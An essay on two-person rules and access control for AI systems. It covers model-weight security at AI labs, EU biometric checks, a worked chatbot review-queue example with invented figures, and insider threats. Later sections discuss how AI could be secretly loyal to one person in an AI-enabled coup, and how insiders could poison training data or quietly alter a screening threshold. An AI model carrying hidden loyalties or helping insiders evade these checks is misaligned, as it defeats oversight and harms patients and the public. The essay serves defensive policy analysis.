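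Anthropic argued for two-party control in *Frontier Model Security* (2023). Nobody would have standing access to the most important systems. Anyone who needed it would ask a colleague for temporary access and explain why. By May 2025 Anthropic had built this into its software. To access weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires. OpenAI described a similar system of temporary access and multi-party approval in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024).

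Anthropic's security standard at the time did not claim to protect against the people who use two-party control. The only insiders it covered were "basic" ones, defined as people with neither standing access to systems that process weights nor the ability to request temporary access. Anyone with either was a "sophisticated" insider and out of scope. Two-party control probably hinders sophisticated insiders anyway, but Anthropic emphasised that it makes the takeover of any one account less likely to expose the weights. An attacker who steals one person's password still needs a colleague's approval.

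This exclusion was new. According to Anthropic's history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), the previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that security must now protect against insider threats, and that Anthropic recommends the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that reaching RAND's fourth security level is now one of these industry recommendations. Anthropic hasn't committed to reaching it alone.

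Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which works well for weights but badly for conversations. If a model takes up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second (both figures are for illustration), copying it takes over eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. A long conversation with a chatbot might take up 50 kilobytes and would leave in a twentieth of a second. A reviewer could also photograph the screen. Organisations therefore have to protect users' conversations by limiting what each reviewer sees.

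### Two people for a face

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule to catch errors in remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rule's start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

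The second person protects anyone the software wrongly matches with, for instance, a wanted criminal, but the two checks may not be very independent. The Act's introductory text allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, and suggests that recording both checks in the system's log could be enough. Two officers looking at the same blurred photograph may both mistake a lookalike for the suspect.

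The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can waive it if two checks would be disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a wrong match could do the most harm.

### One queue under seven measures

Suppose a health service has a chatbot that drafts 1,000 answers a day to patients' questions about their medicines. Ten of the drafts are harmful. Ten reviewers share the work, and each draft needs one approval. Every reviewer can open every record. A reviewer approves one in ten harmful drafts and holds up one in twenty good ones. These figures, and those for the measures that follow, are invented.

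The health service is considering seven measures: redacting records, splitting them, assigning cases at random, hiding reviewers' identities from each other, requiring two approvals, logging access, and screening by machine. Four of them change the daily numbers, and the table adds those four cumulatively.

| Measure added | Harmful answers released per day | Good answers held up per day | Times a person reads a draft per day | Records each reviewer can open per day |
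|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Redact records before review | 1.45 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000, redacted |
| Assign cases at random and close the rest | 1.45 | 50 | 1,000 | 100, redacted |
| Require two approvals | 0.60 | 97 | 2,000 | 200, redacted |
| Let software release 800 drafts | 1.54 | 19 | 400 | 40, redacted |

**Redaction** makes each leak less harmful, but it also makes reviews less accurate because it can hide errors. For example, OpenAI's filter could hide a wrong launch date in the company's sample email. The table assumes that redaction makes 5% of harmful drafts look harmless to every reviewer. The service could let a reviewer reveal a hidden detail with a colleague's approval, as Anthropic does for model weights, but this would take a few minutes and help only when the reviewer suspected that something was missing.

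**Splitting the record** limits each reviewer further. One might see the prescription and another the patient's medical history. This prevents either from leaking the whole record, but also from noticing that a normal dose is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. Splitting also makes double approval harder, because each half needs two reviewers, or four people in total. The health service should probably not split a record when the answer depends on all of it.

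**Random assignment** stops a reviewer from looking up a neighbour or an ex-wife if the system blocks his access to every case he wasn't assigned. It also keeps an outsider from choosing which reviewer to bribe, as long as reviewers can't swap cases. But the reviewer may lack the right expertise, as when a question about chemotherapy goes to someone who knows mostly about skin creams. The service can draw from a pool of specialists instead, but a small pool limits the randomness, since three specialists can form only three different pairs.

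Random assignment also exposes frequent patients to more reviewers, even though each reviewer sees fewer patients. A patient who writes 20 times in a year could have the same reviewer each time, who would know the history. If the system instead picks one of ten reviewers at random each time, an average of nearly nine will have read something about that patient by the end of the year. For somebody famous, or somebody whose cousin works there, this wider exposure may matter more than the reduction in how many patients each reviewer sees.

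**Hiding the other reviewer's identity** makes collusion harder. A corrupt reviewer who doesn't know who else has the case can't ask that person for help without approaching several colleagues, any of whom might report him. But honest reviewers also can't discuss a difficult case or learn from each other, unless the system lets them exchange anonymous messages after both have voted. Anonymity offers little protection in a pool of three specialists, because each reviewer knows the other must be one of two people.

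This is the opposite of the nuclear rule, which requires the two partners to have a clear view of each other. At a vault, one person can do the damage alone, so the other has to be there to notice and raise the alarm. In a review queue, neither person has to watch the other, because the software holds the answer until both have approved it. But the software can't stop either of them from copying what is on the screen. To prevent that, the service would need something closer to the nuclear arrangement, such as a room where reviewers work in view of each other and leave their phones outside.

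**Requiring two approvals** cuts the number of harmful answers released each day from 1.45 to 0.60. If all the reviewers' mistakes were independent, the figure would be about 0.21, but a second reviewer can't catch an error that redaction hides from both. Patients wait longer, because reviewers have twice as much to read and hold up nearly twice as many good answers. Responsibility also becomes less clear, because each reviewer can say he relied on the other when a harmful answer goes out.

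Emergencies need an exception, because a patient who has taken a double dose can't wait until morning for a second approval. The Air Force allows departures from its two-person rule when people's safety or a weapon's security is under immediate threat, but requires a report. A review queue could do the same. An attacker who wants a bad answer released will claim an emergency, though, so someone who had no part in the decision should read every report.

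**Logging access** can deter people and help an investigator afterwards, though it doesn't prevent anyone from reading a record. In August 2014, somebody inside the Doel-4 nuclear reactor in Belgium drained the lubricant from its turbine and caused about $200 million in damage, according to Bunn and Sagan's slides. Investigators never identified the person. The IAEA advises sites to log who opens sensitive information and when, and to protect the log from changes.

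A log is most useful against a reviewer who opens the wrong files. It does little to expose one who opens only his assigned cases and sells what he reads, because his entries look like everybody else's. The IAEA suggests using false targets to catch snoopers, and Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights. The health service could add invented patients to the queue, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. If a scammer writes to one of those addresses, the log shows who had read that patient's record. The drawbacks are that honest staff work under constant surveillance and that whoever reads the logs learns which patients attract attention.

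**Machine screening** reduces exposure the most. In the table's scenario, software releases 800 drafts without human review and sends the other 200 to the reviewers, including nine of the ten harmful ones. People then read drafts 400 times a day instead of 2,000. But the tenth harmful draft goes straight to a patient, which cancels all the accuracy gained from the second approval. If the software missed only one harmful draft in 100, the total would be 0.69 a day, almost as good as when people read everything. The value of machine screening therefore depends mostly on how often the software misses harmful drafts, and the service can learn this only if people keep checking a random sample of the drafts the software releases.

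Screening also concentrates power in whoever controls the software. Security Today reports that CISA's September 2026 guide warns of insiders with privileged access who could poison an AI system's training data or alter its parameters. In the health service, a bribed reviewer can affect at most his 40 drafts a day and can't release any alone, but an engineer who quietly raises the software's threshold can affect all 1,000. The two-person rule should therefore also cover changes to the software. Anthropic already requires additional reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code.

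If a wrong answer could kill a patient, the service should have two people read every draft and accept the exposure.

### What a small circle can hide

These measures also mean that fewer people could notice wrongdoing by the organisation itself. Suppose the health service's managers have taken money from a drug company and secretly instruct the chatbot to recommend the company's product in 20 of the 1,000 daily drafts. At first, each reviewer reads about two of these a day and can search the queue for more. Once the software releases drafts that look medically harmless, the reviewers may never see one.

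Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make this argument on a much larger scale in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse or reveal the plan, but advanced AI could do much of their work. Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders with exclusive access to the strongest systems, and about AI that is secretly loyal to one person. They want several groups to have access to powerful capabilities and independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties. They don't recommend opening the weights to everybody, since an insider with unchecked access could plant the hidden loyalty.

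Limiting access also leaves fewer people who could report wrongdoing. If each person who knew about it had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, somebody would do so 92% of the time in a group of 50 and 23% of the time in a group of five. The real difference is probably larger, because leaders can leave out anyone likely to object. A strict need-to-know rule might have kept Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, from learning of it.

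Employees matter more as a check on a company when few laws govern what it does. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that they were among the few people who could hold their companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them enough, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many risks from AI were not yet regulated. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that OpenAI threatened to take vested shares from departing employees who wouldn't promise not to criticise it. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

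California has since passed a law, SB 53 (2025), that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. It mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so a contractor who rates chatbot answers for a supplier, like the reviewers in Project Lily, probably wouldn't qualify. Contractors may see as much as employees do but have less protection if they speak up.

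Restricting information can also hide a dangerous insider from the people who should stop him. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences guide, he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years. Each base kept its detailed files on him and destroyed them when he moved on. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew about his emails to a suspected terrorist, and each thought the other was monitoring the emails. Wider sharing might have saved lives, but his superiors also held back because they feared seeming discriminatory and the removal process was cumbersome.

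Defenders of narrow access can reply that a whistleblower rarely needs the material that a thief wants. A reviewer who has never read a patient's record can still report that managers ordered favourable answers about a drug, and an engineer who cannot copy the weights can still report a hidden instruction. An organisation can therefore restrict access to the model's weights and patients' records while letting many employees see the model's instructions, who changed them and how often managers overrode a reviewer. This is harder when the evidence of wrongdoing is in the private records.

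Access rules also have to bind the people who write them. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) describes a controversy at CISA, whose acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. The upload was apparently careless rather than malicious, but a leader who can get an exception for convenience can also get one for a malicious purpose. Anthropic addresses this risk by recommending that the industry guard against chief executives, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself" among the things the company wants to prevent.

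Some of Anthropic's recent changes give others a way to check its conduct. In March 2026, it published an update to its internal policy on reporting violations and preventing retaliation, with more channels and a way to ask informal questions. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate sections on selecting those reviewers and on their access. These are still only written rules, and reviewers can examine only what the company shows them.

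The health service could also have an outside auditor, chosen by somebody other than its managers, draw a random sample from all 1,000 drafts, including those the software released. By reading 50 drafts a day, the auditor would see about one of the 20 bribed answers each day and around 20 in a month, which might be enough to reveal the pattern. The auditor would also be another insider, trusted with 50 patients' records a day.
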